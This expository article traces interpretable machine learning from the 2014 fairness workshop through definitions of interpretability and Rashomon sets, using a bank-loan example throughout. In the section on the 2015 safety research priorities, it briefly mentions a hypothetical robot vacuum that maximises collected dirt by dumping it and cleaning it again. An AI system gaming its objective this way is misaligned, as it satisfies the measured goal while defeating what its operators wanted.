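# Explaining machine learning decisions to people: the questions of 2014, the interpretable models proposed, and what explanations achieve

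## What researchers asked of machine learning in 2014

In machine learning, a computer works out a decision procedure from recorded examples, whereas older software needed a programmer to write it. Banks, employers, hospitals, schools and police forces use such procedures to decide about people, or to advise the staff who decide. Many of these procedures give no reason that anyone could check. Researchers in interpretable machine learning, also called explainable AI, look for ways to supply those reasons. In December 2014 and January 2015, several groups listed what they thought machine learning still lacked. Only some of the lists included reasons that people can follow.

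### A refused loan

Suppose a bank refuses someone a loan on a computer's advice. The bank has records of 10,000 earlier loans, which show properties of each borrower, such as income, existing debts and missed payments, and whether the borrower repaid the loan. The recorded properties used as input to the computation are called features. A learning algorithm searches for a formula or a set of rules that predicts the right outcome from the features for as many of the old loans as possible. This search is called training, and it produces a model. The bank's model is a classifier, because it assigns each applicant to one of a fixed set of classes, here "will repay" and "will default".

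To test the model, the bank keeps, say, 2,000 of its records out of the training and compares the model's answers on them with what happened. If 1,700 answers are right, the test accuracy is 85 per cent. The bank can use that figure to estimate how many errors to expect among applicants who resemble the old ones, but not to learn why the model refused a particular applicant. A model with high accuracy may still refuse people for a bad reason, such as a postcode that stands in for their race.

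Often nobody at the bank can give the reason either. A black box is a model that turns inputs into outputs in a way people cannot follow, because it is too complex or because its owner keeps it secret. Publishing a model removes only the secrecy, so it helps the applicant if the model is five rules but very little if it is a million numbers.

One remedy is to train an interpretable model, whose workings a person can read and follow, so that the model serves as its own explanation. The bank's model might refuse applicants who missed a payment in the past year and owe more than half a year's income, and accept everyone else. The other remedy is to keep the black box and add a post-hoc explanation, which is an account of the model's output produced afterwards by a separate procedure. For instance, a note might tell the applicant that her existing debts counted most heavily against her. She can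 check the short rule against her own papers, but the note is harder to check because the procedure behind it may have simplified the model or got it wrong. Researchers call an explanation faithful when it correctly describes what produced the output, which is true of an interpretable model by construction but has to be shown for a post-hoc explanation.

People also want explanations of different scope. The applicant wants to know why the model made its decision about her, while a regulator wants to know how it treats applicants in general and whether some group fares worse. The short rule provides both explanations. For a black box, the two can differ, because debts may have counted most for this applicant but not for the next, and a summary that fits most applicants may not fit her.

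The problem is newer than AI itself. An expert system reasons from if-then rules supplied by specialists, so it can explain a conclusion by displaying the rules it applied. Boston University's *AI Research Seeks to Grow Trust between Humans and Computers* describes early facial recognition as a system in which programmers wrote rules for skin colour or the shape of a nose, and people could learn how the machine had reached a conclusion by finding which rules it had used. Such systems had a narrow range because no programmer can write a rule for everything a system will meet. *AI Researcher Manuela Veloso* (Kumar, 2016) reproduces a research proposal in which Veloso, a roboticist, counts automated theorem provers and constraint solvers among the older programs whose inferences came with the underlying rules. Learning from data removed the need to write the rules, but it also removed the ready-made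 explanation they provided.

### The fairness workshop of 12 December 2014

NIPS (now NeurIPS), the conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, is a yearly meeting of machine learning researchers. The main conference of the 2014 meeting in Montreal accepted 414 of 1,678 submitted papers, including one on the Bayesian Case Model, which explains groups of data by typical examples. Two days of workshops followed. Moritz Hardt of IBM Research and Solon Barocas of Princeton University organised one of them, Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning. In September 2014, Hardt had argued for a general audience in *How big data is unfair* that machine learning is not fair by default.

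The organisers took their cue from the White House. At the start of 2014 President Obama had ordered a 90-day review of "big data", the large-scale collection and analysis of records. As the workshop's announcement, NeurIPS's *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning*, relates, the resulting report warned that decisions based on such data could discriminate even where nobody intended it, and could add to the burdens of groups already at a disadvantage. Its writers also saw a threat to personal autonomy in an "opaque decision-making environment" and an "impenetrable set of algorithms". They asked for more technical expertise against discrimination and for more research. Hardt and Barocas answered with four questions to the machine learning community:

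- How can a classifier be accurate and free of discriminatory bias, and which formal definitions of fairness mean anything?
- How can researchers design "expressive yet easily interpretable classifiers"?
- Can a classifier stay accurate once the public knows which signals it relies on?
- Are there practical ways to test whether an existing classifier complies with a policy?

The second question is about models that are interpretable yet expressive. An expressive kind of model can represent many different relations between the features and the outcome, including complicated ones. The bank's two-condition rule is easy to read but not expressive. The word "yet" implies that the two qualities conflict, an assumption researchers have since disputed.

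The third question concerns a drawback of openness. If the bank announces that it counts an applicant's credit cards, applicants can cancel cards the week before they apply. They then look safer but are no more likely to repay, so the feature stops predicting repayment. A feature such as missed payments stays more reliable, since the main way to improve it is to pay on time. Whether a bank can explain its model without making it less accurate therefore depends partly on which features the model uses.

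Discrimination and opacity are separate faults, although the White House report treated them together. A model can discriminate or treat every group alike whether or not people can read it, but a readable model is easier to check for discrimination. The fourth question suggests another way to check, by testing a classifier without reading it.

The mathematician Cathy O'Neil spoke on the closing panel and wrote up the day on her blog, mathbabe, in *Fairness, accountability, and transparency in big data models* (2014). She missed the first two talks and part of the third, which was by Hanna Wallach, a machine learning researcher at Microsoft who had moved into computational social science. Wallach wanted social scientists to work alongside machine learning specialists, and divided models into predictive, explanatory and exploratory ones. An explanatory model accounts for something in the world,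 such as why borrowers default. Explaining why a model refused someone a loan is a different task, and using the same word for both has caused a good deal of confusion.

Michael Tschantz presented work with Anupam Datta that amounts to an answer to the fourth question. They started a set of browsers with no history, treated each as a fictitious user, and recorded which advertisements Google displayed. Fictitious men saw far more advertisements for positions paying over $200,000 than otherwise identical women did, though these were really advertisements for career coaching. Tschantz and Datta found this difference without access to Google's models, but they could not tell where it came from, since the advertisers might have chosen to target men. O'Neil added that Google constantly changes its algorithm and advertising budgets vary, so the same test an hour later might give a different result.

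Deleting race from the data does not remove its influence if a postcode carries much the same information. Sorelle Friedler, Carlos Scheidegger and Suresh Venkatasubramanian precisely defined when that information is gone. They also proposed repairing the data by ranking people within their own group and giving the model only the rank. In O'Neil's example, a mathematics department that wants 40 per cent of its graduate students to be women ranks men and women separately and makes offers from the top of each list. O'Neil described this as essentially affirmative action and approved of it.

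Other speakers were closer to law and policy. Ed Felten and Josh Kroll proposed using cryptography to prove that an organisation had applied the same algorithm to everyone. David Robinson and Harlan Yu reported on their work with civil rights groups and policymakers in Washington, and the discussion turned to how strongly legislators respond to individual stories. On the panel, Rayid Ghani described a system that tells teachers which students are at risk of dropping out, and discussed how transparent it could or should be. Foster Provost described a way to explain single decisions made by a black box. The panel also argued over whether lenders should publish their credit scoring models, which is the third question applied to the refused loan.

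None of the talks in O'Neil's account presented a classifier that people could read. Provost's contribution came closest to the second question, but it was a post-hoc explanation. Contributed papers may have done more, but the workshop book that NIPS (2014) printed for participants does not list them. Its page on the fairness workshop gives only an abstract and the organisers' names. The book also lists no papers for a workshop on clinical data held the same day. That workshop's organisers invited work on predicting patients' outcomes and selecting features from messy medical records, but did not mention explanation to doctors or patients.

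### People in the learning loop

The next day, 13 December, a workshop called Human Propelled Machine Learning dealt with people in another role. Its organisers, Baraniuk, Mozer and colleagues, observed in *Human Propelled Machine Learning* that people usually prepare the data beforehand and interpret the results afterwards. The workshop was about systems in which people take part between these steps, so that each human response changes what the computer does next. For example, an adaptive test picks the next question according to the answers so far, and a teaching program chooses lessons in the same way.

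One of the organisers' examples touches on interpretation. A topic model sorts the words of a document collection into groups that tend to occur together, such as "court, judge, appeal". In interactive topic modelling, a person reads the groups and reports how they interpret them, and the computer uses this to refine the model. Human understanding therefore influences the training, whereas in the bank's case it comes in only after the model is finished, if at all.

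The organisers acknowledged that people make mistakes, get lazy or game the system, and want to answer as few questions as possible. The algorithm therefore needs a statistical model of how people behave as well as one of the data. Baraniuk and colleagues set the goal of optimising a quantity that one can obtain only by evaluating human responses. They did not apply this goal to explanations, but it is useful for explanation research. The bank can compute test accuracy from its 2,000 spare records, but it has to show people the explanation to find out whether an applicant understands the reason for her refusal.

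### The research priorities of January 2015

A third list came from researchers concerned with the safety of AI. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit founded in 2014, published an open letter calling for research to keep AI "robust and beneficial". Research leaders from Facebook, IBM and Microsoft signed it, as did the founders of DeepMind. A document of research priorities accompanied the letter. AI Magazine later published a version of this document as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016), by which time the letter had more than 8,000 signatures.

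The near-term priorities cover the economy, law and ethics, and computer science. The computer science priorities have four aims. Verification means proving that a system satisfies its formal requirements. Validity means making sure that a system which meets those requirements does not still behave badly. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner could maximise the dirt it collects by dumping the dirt and cleaning it up again. Security means protecting a system from manipulation by outsiders, and control means that people can intervene once it is running.

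None of the four aims is to explain decisions to the people they affect. The aims concern guarantees about behaviour, and a proof that a system meets its specification can reassure an engineer without telling an applicant why they were refused. Some of the aims would still be easier to achieve if people could follow the system's reasons. For instance, an operator deciding whether to override a machine does better knowing why it is acting as it does. A longer companion text, *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*, comes closer to asking for explanations in its remarks on ethics. It calls for transparency in systems with explicit ethical rules, and warns that people may not be able to inspect the values a machine learns from human behaviour.

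### A grant for explanations

Part of the money that followed went to research on explanation. Elon Musk gave $10 million after the letter appeared, and later in 2015 the Future of Life Institute announced about $7 million for 37 teams, chosen from nearly 300 applicants, in *$11M AI safety research program launched*. One of the teams was Veloso's at Carnegie Mellon University, whose project Kumar lists as "Explanations for Complex AI Systems", with a recommended amount of $200,000.

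Veloso's reasons for wanting explanations differed from those of the fairness workshop. Hardt and Barocas had wanted outsiders to be able to scrutinize decisions and catch bad ones. Veloso's proposal was about machines that sense and act, such as autopilots and service robots, and in it she argued that people would accept and trust these machines more if they could question them. Dan Weld, who held another of the 2015 grants, also put trust first, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Explainable AI* (2017). Trust and scrutiny can conflict, because an explanation that makes people trust a system is harmful when the system is wrong.

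The project worked with CoBots, wheeled robots that carry objects and escort visitors around the university's buildings. They had covered more than 1,000 kilometres, mostly out of their makers' sight. The main result is a method by which a robot narrates its route in English. Rosenthal, Selvaraj and Veloso (2016), in *Verbalization*, let the listener set three things:

| Setting | What it changes | Choices |
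|---|---|---|
| Abstraction | The vocabulary | Four levels, from map coordinates to rooms and corridors |
| Locality | The part of the route | The whole route, one building or floor, or the surroundings of one landmark |
| Specificity | The amount of detail | An overview, a summary for each floor, or every stretch |

The program labels the points on the route with names from the map, selects the part the listener cares about and divides it into segments. It fills in a sentence template for each segment and joins the sentences. For a trip from an office on the third floor to one on the seventh, the most detailed setting produces seven clauses that mention the lift, a bridge and a kitchen. A person who walked with the robot and wants only the distance gets "I traveled 56.18 meters and took 75 seconds on the 7th floor."

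To test the method, Rosenthal and colleagues generated 24 random routes and ran each through all 36 combinations of settings, producing 864 narratives. Detailed narratives averaged between 55 and 104 words, depending on the vocabulary, and overviews between 10 and 18. These counts show that the settings change the text as intended, but no listeners took part, so the test didn't measure whether the narratives help people understand the robot. The institute lists the paper among the results of its grant, although only the US Department of Defense is listed as a funder in the acknowledgements.

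A second paper from the project did involve users. Vittorio Perera and colleagues studied how people ask a robot for more or less detail, and trained a language model to translate these requests into the three settings. Kumar reprints the paper's abstract.

The narratives describe a route but not why the robot took it. They are also translated from the route plan, so a robot that had strayed from its plan would need a record of the actual trip to report it. In slides from January 2017, Veloso (2017) lists questions a person might ask a CoBot, including "Which path did you take?" and "Why are you late?" A log of positions is enough to answer the first, but answering the second requires giving a cause. In 2016 Veloso still described asking robots for the reasons behind their choices as something for the future.

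In a master's thesis from the same group, *Verbalization of Service Robot Experience as Explanations in Language*, Selvaraj (2017) moved towards that kind of question by turning to image classification, where the model is trained and has no route plan to translate. His procedure finds the regions of an image that mattered most to the classification, measures their relative importance and puts the result into a sentence. Like the note to the refused applicant, the sentence is a post-hoc explanation of a single decision and may not be faithful to the model.

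## What makes a model comprehensible

An interpretable model can serve as its own explanation only if people can read it. In 2014, researchers usually judged this by counting the model's parts, and *Comprehensibility of classification trees*, a paper from that year, lists the usual counts. For a decision tree, which passes each case through a series of questions, researchers counted the leaves, where the tree gives its answer. For a set of if-then rules, they counted combinations of conditions. For a neural network, which computes its output through layers of weighted sums, they counted the connections.

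A computer can do this counting while it trains a model, so it can favour a small model over a larger one of similar accuracy. In *Research directions in interpretable machine learning models* (2013), Van Belle and Lisboa still called it a hypothesis that people understand smaller models better. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018) quotes Michael Pazzani's complaint from 2000 that no study had shown this.

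### Freitas's objections to size

Alex Freitas, a computer scientist at the University of Kent, collected the objections in *Comprehensible Classification Models* (2014), which uses "comprehensible" and "interpretable" interchangeably. Counting a model's parts measures its form but not its meaning. Suppose the bank has two trees with five leaves each. In the first, a higher income always makes a refusal less likely, while in the second, income helps an applicant up to a point and then counts against her. Loan officers will probably accept the first tree and be puzzled by the second, though both are the same size. Freitas therefore recommended monotonicity constraints, which let a feature push the prediction in only one direction.

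A model can also be too small. A doctor who knows that a disease has many causes is unlikely to trust a tree that diagnoses it with one question. A survey by Hiva Allahyari and Niklas Lavesson (2011), in which students compared pairs of models, is poor support for the claim that people can find larger models easier to understand. Freitas cited it for that claim, but *What makes classification trees comprehensible?* (Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues, 2016) reports the opposite result from the same survey. The experiments in *On Cognitive Preferences* gave a firmer but more modest result, finding no evidence that people prefer shorter rules. People may still understand a short rule better without preferring it.

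### Five kinds of readable model

Freitas compared five kinds of model that people commonly call readable. A decision tree is easy to draw, and every case starts at the top question, so a reader sees at once which feature the tree relies on most. But the same group of questions may have to be repeated on several branches. Separate if-then rules avoid this repetition. In a rule list, however, the first rule that applies decides the case, so a reader at the tenth rule has to remember that the first nine did not apply. A decision table has a row for each combination of values, so the reader only has to find the right row. Business students in one experiment did better with tables than with trees or rules, but a full table for ten yes-or-no features needs 1,024 rows.

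The nearest-neighbour method looks up the most similar old cases and copies their outcome, so it has no general rule to read. Instead, the bank could show the applicant three earlier borrowers like her who defaulted. She can judge how similar they are if the records have five features, but hardly if they have 200. A Bayesian network is a diagram whose arrows link features that depend on one another, with a table of probabilities for each feature. It shows which features are directly related to the outcome, but the reader has to combine the probabilities and may mistake an arrow for a cause. Freitas did not declare any of the five types of model best for every user.

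### 41 rules and 29,050 rules

Two users whom Freitas contrasted show that a model's size does little to settle whether people find it comprehensible. The first were Earth scientists who worked with Schwabacher and Langley on a model that uses climate records to predict how green each part of the Earth looks to a satellite, described in *Discovering Communicable Scientific Knowledge from Spatio-Temporal Data* (2001). The scientists had already published a model with two equations, one for warmer places and one for cooler ones. Its predictions had a correlation of about 0.86 with the measurements, where 1 would be a perfect match. A learning program raised this to 0.91, but its model had 41 rules. The scientists found so many rules overwhelming, and some made no sense.

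Each of the 41 rules also contained a linear equation, a weighted sum of climate measurements, so the scientists had more to read than the number of rules suggests. Schwabacher and Langley then forced the program to produce fewer, broader rules. With seven rules the correlation was still 0.89, and with two it was 0.85. They also made the rules easier to understand without removing any, by colouring a world map to show where each of six rules applied. The scientists recognised major features of climate and terrain on the map, which gave them clues to what each rule meant.

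The other user, in a medical study by Shusaku Tsumoto (2000), went through 29,050 rules and picked out 220 as interesting or unexpected. How many rules are too many depends on what the reader wants to do with them. Someone looking for surprises can consider rules one at a time and discard most of them, but the Earth scientists wanted one model they could explain to colleagues, so all its rules had to make sense together.

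### Lipton's three kinds of transparency

Zachary Lipton went further and doubted that researchers who called their models interpretable meant the same thing. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, separated post-hoc explanations from transparency, an understanding of how the model itself works, and divided transparency into three:

- **Simulatability.** A person can take the inputs and the model and work through every step to the prediction in a reasonable time.
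- **Decomposability.** Each input, weight and calculation has a meaning that someone can put into words.
- **Algorithmic transparency.** People understand the training procedure, for instance well enough to prove that it always arrives at a single solution.

Simulatability has two versions, because following one case through a model may take far less effort than understanding the whole model. Decomposability is less reliable than it seems. Lipton gives the example of a linear model of flu risk, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. The weight for vaccination may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. If the model leaves out age, vaccination can partly act as a proxy for it, and a positive weight is then easy to read as "vaccination raises the risk", which is false.

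Lipton concluded that "neither linear models, rule-based systems, nor decision trees are intrinsically interpretable", since a compact neural network may be easier to follow than a huge tree. In *On the Semantic Interpretability of Artificial Intelligence Models*, Silva, André Freitas and Handschuh (2019) contrast this with an older view, from a 2007 review by Sotiris Kotsiantis, that trees and rules are naturally easy to interpret. They agree with Lipton to the extent that designers have to work to make a model interpretable and can't rely on its type alone.

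### Testing interpretability on people

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) defined interpretability as the ability to explain or show something to people in terms they can follow. The definition is loose, and most of their paper is about how to test whether a model meets it. They complained that researchers relied on knowing interpretability when they saw it. For example, someone might declare all rule lists interpretable and then compete to produce the most accurate one, without asking whether all of them are equally readable.

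Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguished three kinds of test by who takes part and what they do. In an application-grounded test, real users do their real work, as when loan officers use the bank's model to look for wrongful refusals. The test should also compare the model's explanations with ones written by people. A human-grounded test is cheaper because it uses a simpler task that requires no special training. Participants might choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output for a new case, or work out what change to a case would alter the output. A functionally-grounded test involves no people and uses a measurable stand-in, such as the number of rules. Doshi-Velez and Kim accepted stand-ins mainly where earlier experiments with people had validated them. Model size is a stand-in, and Pazzani complained that nobody had done the experiments needed to validate it.

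They also hypothesized that how much a reader can manage depends on time and expertise. A doctor at a bedside has minutes, while a scientist may have days. Experts group facts into larger units that psychologists call chunks, so a neurologist may take in "neurological disorder" as one item where a layperson sees a dozen diagnoses. Experts may also prefer a somewhat larger model if it confirms what they know. If these hypotheses are right, two models of the same size can differ greatly in how hard they are for a given reader to understand, and the difficulty of each model can vary between readers.

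### Four hard cases

The definitions lead to different verdicts on models that are simple in only one respect. One example is a linear model with 1,000 plainly named features, and another is a decision tree 20 questions deep in which each question is clear. A third is the model 2a − b + 3c, where a, b and c are numbers from a neural network and nobody knows what they measure. A fourth is a short rule that patients with asthma have a low risk of dying of pneumonia, based on a model that Rich Caruana and colleagues described in 2015 and Lipton also discusses. Patients with asthma did die less often in the data, because hospitals treated them more aggressively. A hospital that used the rule to decide who needs urgent care would withdraw the treatment that had kept these patients alive.

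| Standard | 1,000 terms | Deep tree | Three opaque terms | Asthma rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few parts | Fails | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| A person can take in the whole model | Fails | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| A person can work out one prediction | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Every part has a meaning | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| People understand the training | Passes | Partly | Last step at most | Depends on the algorithm |
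| The model fits expert knowledge | Needs checking | Needs checking | Nobody can check | Fails |

Lipton's simulatability can be judged by the size of the whole tree or by the path a single case takes through it, and the two differ greatly for the deep tree. With every branch filled, it has 2²⁰ leaves, about a million, but a single case meets only 20 questions. Piltaver and colleagues offer some support for judging by the path. They asked 69 people 98 questions about trees, and what mattered most was how far down the tree a person had to go for the answer. But their trees had at most 11 leaves, so the result may not apply to one with a million. The tree is rated mixed in the training column because the usual procedure for growing trees is easy to describe but unstable. Van Belle and Lisboa warn that small changes in the data can produce different rules.

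The linear model has 1,000 terms, too many to multiply and add by hand, but anyone can read what a given weight means, with the caution about flu in mind. The opaque model is easy to calculate, but even a specialist could not explain it. If a is 1, b is 4 and c is 2, the score is 4, but the patient learns nothing about her illness from that calculation.

Doshi-Velez and Kim's tests divide the same models differently again. The opaque model does better on a count of terms, and also when people are asked to predict its output, since they only have to do the sum. The linear model does better when they are asked what change would alter the decision. If an applicant's total is 2 points below the pass mark and each missed payment takes off 3 points, she can see that one fewer missed payment would have been enough, without knowing any other weight. On the opaque model she could calculate the necessary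 change in *a* but would not know how to bring it about.

The asthma rule is easy to follow but dangerous to use. Van Belle and Lisboa required an interpretable model to "map onto domain knowledge", which the rule does not. *On Cognitive Preferences* likewise treats plausibility, how convincing a rule seems, as part of interpretability, and argues that equally accurate rules can differ in it. By contrast, *Machine Learning for Medicine Must Be Interpretable, Shareable, Reproducible and Accountable* (2025) says that interpretable models benefit people by letting them check the models' reasoning against medical knowledge or learn something new from it. Such checking is worthwhile only if a readable model can be wrong, so it seems better to keep readability separate from agreement with experts. A definition that combines them would call the asthma rule uninterpretable even when a doctor understands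 it and rejects it. An application-grounded test would show whether doctors reject the rule or follow it because it is so clear.

### Whether "interpretable" names a single property

Lipton inferred from such conflicts that interpretability is "not a monolithic concept". The argument runs as follows:

1. If "interpretable" named a single property, sound tests for it would broadly agree about the same model.
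2. Researchers use the word for models that a person can simulate and for models whose parts have a meaning, among other things.
3. The model with 1,000 terms has meaningful parts but nobody can simulate it, and the opaque model is the other way round.
4. Neither quality therefore implies the other, and "interpretable" does not name a single property.

Simulatability and decomposability could conflict and still measure a single property if they were only imperfect signs of it. Blood pressure and weight are signs of health in this way, and their readings often conflict. But researchers have offered simulatability and decomposability as accounts of what interpretability is. Narrowing the word would not remove the conflict. Silva and colleagues report that Or Biran and Courtenay Cotton reserve "interpretability" for an understanding of a model's internal operations. That excludes post-hoc explanations,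 but simulatability and decomposability both concern internal operations, so both still count.

A better reply is that interpretability depends on the audience as well as the model. According to *A Framework for Generating Artificial Datasets to Validate Absolute and Relative Position* (2025), David Danks and Zhou argue that a model is interpretable for a particular audience, such as engineers, users or the people it affects, each with their own goals. The 1,000-term model may be interpretable for an applicant who wants to find out how to get a loan, but not for a regulator who wants to understand the whole policy.

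Under this reply, "interpretable" has a definite meaning once the users and task are specified, but Lipton's conclusion about the word used alone still holds. The claim "Decision trees are interpretable" is incomplete until it names the users and task, and anyone who completes it has to test the model on them. Lipton similarly wrote that any claim about interpretability should fix a specific definition.

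### Definitions in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have still not agreed on a definition of interpretability. In *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025) quote Kevin Murphy's 2023 view that no universal mathematical definition exists or ever will, then propose one that is relative to a user. They compare two ways of getting from a case to an answer. In the first, the model computes its output and someone translates it into human terms. In the second, someone translates the inputs into human terms and the user draws the conclusion. The model is interpretable to that user if both ways give the same answer for every possible input x, that is, if τ(m(x)) = h(τ(x)), where m is the model, h is the user's reasoning and τ is the translation. If this holds for only some inputs, the model is partly interpretable.

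Checking every possible input is impossible even for a small picture, since a hundred black-or-white pixels allow 2¹⁰⁰ pictures, or about 10³⁰. Barbiero and colleagues wrongly put this above the number of atoms in the observable universe, which is usually estimated at around 10⁸⁰. They propose describing each picture by a few concepts, such as "red", that keep the information the task needs. Ten yes-or-no concepts leave only 1,024 combinations. The translation into concepts also has to preserve meaning, just as "red" can be translated into Latin as *rubrum* but not as *unum*, which means "one".

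By this definition, the three-term model is uninterpretable to a doctor until someone finds out what a, b and c stand for. The asthma rule is harder to classify, because the definition leaves open what h is. The two routes give different answers for the first patient with asthma if h is the doctor's own medical judgement, but they always agree if h is her prediction of the rule's answer. The first reading fits one of the paper's examples, in which a person decides whether a number is even. The second fits the older idea that the paper sets out to formalise, that a user can correctly predict a method's results.

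*Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) more clearly allows a wrong model to be interpretable. It bases interpretability on understanding the model's structure, so Newton's law of gravitation is as interpretable with a gravitational constant of 1 as with the true value. By that standard, the asthma rule would be interpretable too. For a full understanding, the paper also considers whether people can query the model, see its code, read how its makers trained it, and retrain it themselves.

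*An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing* (2025) leaves the definition of interpretability to experts in a field, who list constraints that a model must meet in full to count as interpretable. Training then searches for the most accurate model that meets them. Anyone can check the result against the list, but the list may still be a poor guide to what customers understand. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) similarly minimizes error on the condition that the model is interpretable to a given user, and calls it an open question how to define that condition formally.

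Some authors use "interpretable" differently. In *Towards Public Administration Research Based on Interpretable Machine Learning* (2026), interpretable machine learning means ordinary machine learning with an added interpretation step, so the model may remain a black box. The survey *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) had already criticized the literature as hard to follow, even for specialists, because papers with "explainability" in the title are sometimes about interpretable models, and vice versa.

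## Why learned decisions are hard to explain

Many learned decisions would be hard to explain even if researchers agreed on a definition of interpretability. A model may combine its features so that no feature's role can be explained separately, and many models may fit the same data but reach their decisions in different ways. People also think in concepts that the model does not use, and they may change their behaviour once they know its rules.

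### Features that act together

The bank's two-condition rule refuses applicants who missed a payment in the past year and owe more than half a year's income. Suppose an applicant meets both conditions and asks how much of the refusal was due to her debts. She would have got the loan if her debts had been smaller, or if she had not missed the payment. Each condition therefore seems to account for the whole refusal, and the two shares add up to 200 per cent.

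If the rule used "or" instead of "and", either condition would be enough for a refusal. She would still have been refused with smaller debts, because of the missed payment, or with a clean payment record, because of the debts. By the same test, neither feature had any influence, although together they decided the case. When features act jointly, methods that give each one a share of the influence need a convention for dividing it.

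When a decision depends on a combination of two features, an explanation can report that combination. But 30 features form 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three, and a complex model may use many of them at once. A random forest, for instance, takes a vote among many decision trees. Breiman (2001), the statistician who developed random forests, called it "a Herculean task" to work out how 100 trees reached their vote.

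### Two loan models with rival reasons

Features are correlated when they tend to rise and fall together, as income does with the typical income in a person's postcode. Suppose the bank has two models. Model A's score is the applicant's income in thousands. Model B's score is half of that income plus half of the typical income in the applicant's postcode, also in thousands. Both accept applicants who score 30 or more.

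| Person | Income | Typical income in postcode | Score in A | Score in B | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borrower 1 | 20 | 22 | 20 | 21 | Both refuse |
| Borrower 2 | 26 | 24 | 26 | 25 | Both refuse |
| Borrower 3 | 36 | 34 | 36 | 35 | Both accept |
| Borrower 4 | 44 | 46 | 44 | 45 | Both accept |
| New applicant | 34 | 22 | 34 | 28 | A accepts, B refuses |

The models make the same decisions about all four borrowers in the records, but for different reasons. In model A, borrower 2 falls 4 points short because of her income. In model B, she falls 5 points short, 2 because of her income and 3 because of her postcode. A faithful explanation of model B would therefore give her postcode as the main reason, and postcode may be a stand-in for race.

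Testing the models on spare records does not help tell them apart if those borrowers also earn about as much as their neighbours. The models' scores differ clearly only for someone like the new applicant, who earns far more than her neighbours. If everyone in the records earned exactly as much as their neighbours, any split of the weight between the two incomes would give the same scores, so infinitely many models would fit equally well.

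Correlation between features can also produce coefficients that look absurd. *The Price of Interpretability* (Bertsimas, Jaillet and colleagues, 2019) estimates children's ages from their height and weight, measured on comparable scales. The two features had a correlation of 0.9, and the best linear model was 2.12 × height − 0.94 × weight. Heavier children are usually older, but the coefficient for weight is negative because it compares children of the same height. In a model that used weight alone, the coefficient would be positive, at about 0.97 (0.9 × 2.12 − 0.94).

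Interpreting the formula one feature at a time can be badly misleading. The full model has a mean squared error of 0.25. Keeping only its height term raises the error to 1.13, and keeping only its weight term raises it to 4.74, which is worse than the 2.04 from ignoring both features.

### The Rashomon set

Correlation is only one reason different models can fit the same data about equally well. Breiman called this phenomenon the Rashomon Effect, after a Japanese film in which four witnesses report the same facts about a crime but tell very different stories. There are about 140,000 ways to choose five of 30 features for a linear equation, and usually many of the resulting equations have an error within 1 per cent of the lowest. Breiman illustrated this with three such equations. Only one feature appears in two of them, with a weight of −0.6 in one and −13.2 in the other.

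Breiman saw the same effect in other kinds of model. Removing a random 2 or 3 per cent of the data could produce a quite different decision tree with almost the same test error. When he trained a small neural network on data with only three features, 100 times from random starting points, he got 32 distinct solutions with about the same error.

Later researchers turned the observation into a definition. Choose a class of models M, such as all decision trees up to four questions deep, and a loss L, a number that is lower for better models. Let m* be the model with the lowest loss. The Rashomon set for a tolerance ε is then

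R(ε) = { m in M : L(m) ≤ (1 + ε) × L(m*) }.

*SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (Arslan, van der Linden and colleagues, 2025) uses this form. Its loss is the share of wrong answers plus a penalty λ for each leaf. Suppose λ is 0.01 and the best tree has 15 per cent errors and five leaves, so its loss is 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.20. With ε = 0.05, the limit is 0.20 × 1.05 = 0.21. A tree with 17 per cent errors and four leaves has a loss of 0.21, just within the limit, while one with 15 per cent errors and seven leaves has a loss of 0.22 and exceeds it. Other papers add ε to the lowest loss instead of multiplying, as *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) does for models that predict reoffending.

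### How large the sets are

The size of a Rashomon set depends on the data, the class of models, the loss and the tolerance. Decision trees are one of the few classes for which researchers can list the whole set. *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (2022) presented TreeFARMS, a program that is guaranteed to find every tree in the set. *Falling Trees* (2026) reports that TreeFARMS found an average of about 4,142 trees on one set of reoffending records, 426 on another and 120 on census data. Allowing only a special kind of tree for ranking people by risk reduced the 4,142 trees to 16 with almost the same loss, but on the census data it left a single tree that was clearly worse than the unrestricted ones.

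Other sets are far larger. Arslan and colleagues warn that ten features and a depth of four may give more than 10¹² trees. In *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS*, Heile, McTavish and colleagues (2026) found over a million near-optimal trees on each of two data sets. Even so, good models are rare among all possible models. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) defines the Rashomon ratio as the volume of the accurate models divided by the volume of the whole class. Heile and colleagues cite measurements showing that this ratio can be around 10⁻³⁷ per cent even for a large set.

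These counts are probably too low, because the programs let a tree split a number such as income at only a few preset values. *ArborEnum* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) allowed a split between any two values in the data, which gives 27,237 possible split points for the census data. It showed that using only a few preset values can miss many good trees, some important features and some people for whom good trees disagree. Counting the good trees exactly for the census data took about 39 hours.

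For linear models with uncorrelated features, *Model Selection and Averaging* (2026) proves an upper limit on the number of models that can stay within the tolerance. Each extra feature adds some estimation error, so a model with too many features exceeds the tolerance. If a model can use no more than five of 30 features, at most 174,436 models qualify.

### What causes the sets and what they change

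Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, attributes the Rashomon effect, in which many models predict about equally well, largely to noise. In noisy data, two applicants with identical features may have different outcomes, so no model can predict every outcome correctly. Complex models then do poorly on new cases, analysts turn to simpler ones, and a larger share of those perform about equally well. Rudin also argues that a large set of equally good models is likely to contain one that people can read. She expects a weaker effect in image recognition, where there is less noise because a photograph of a chair always shows a chair.

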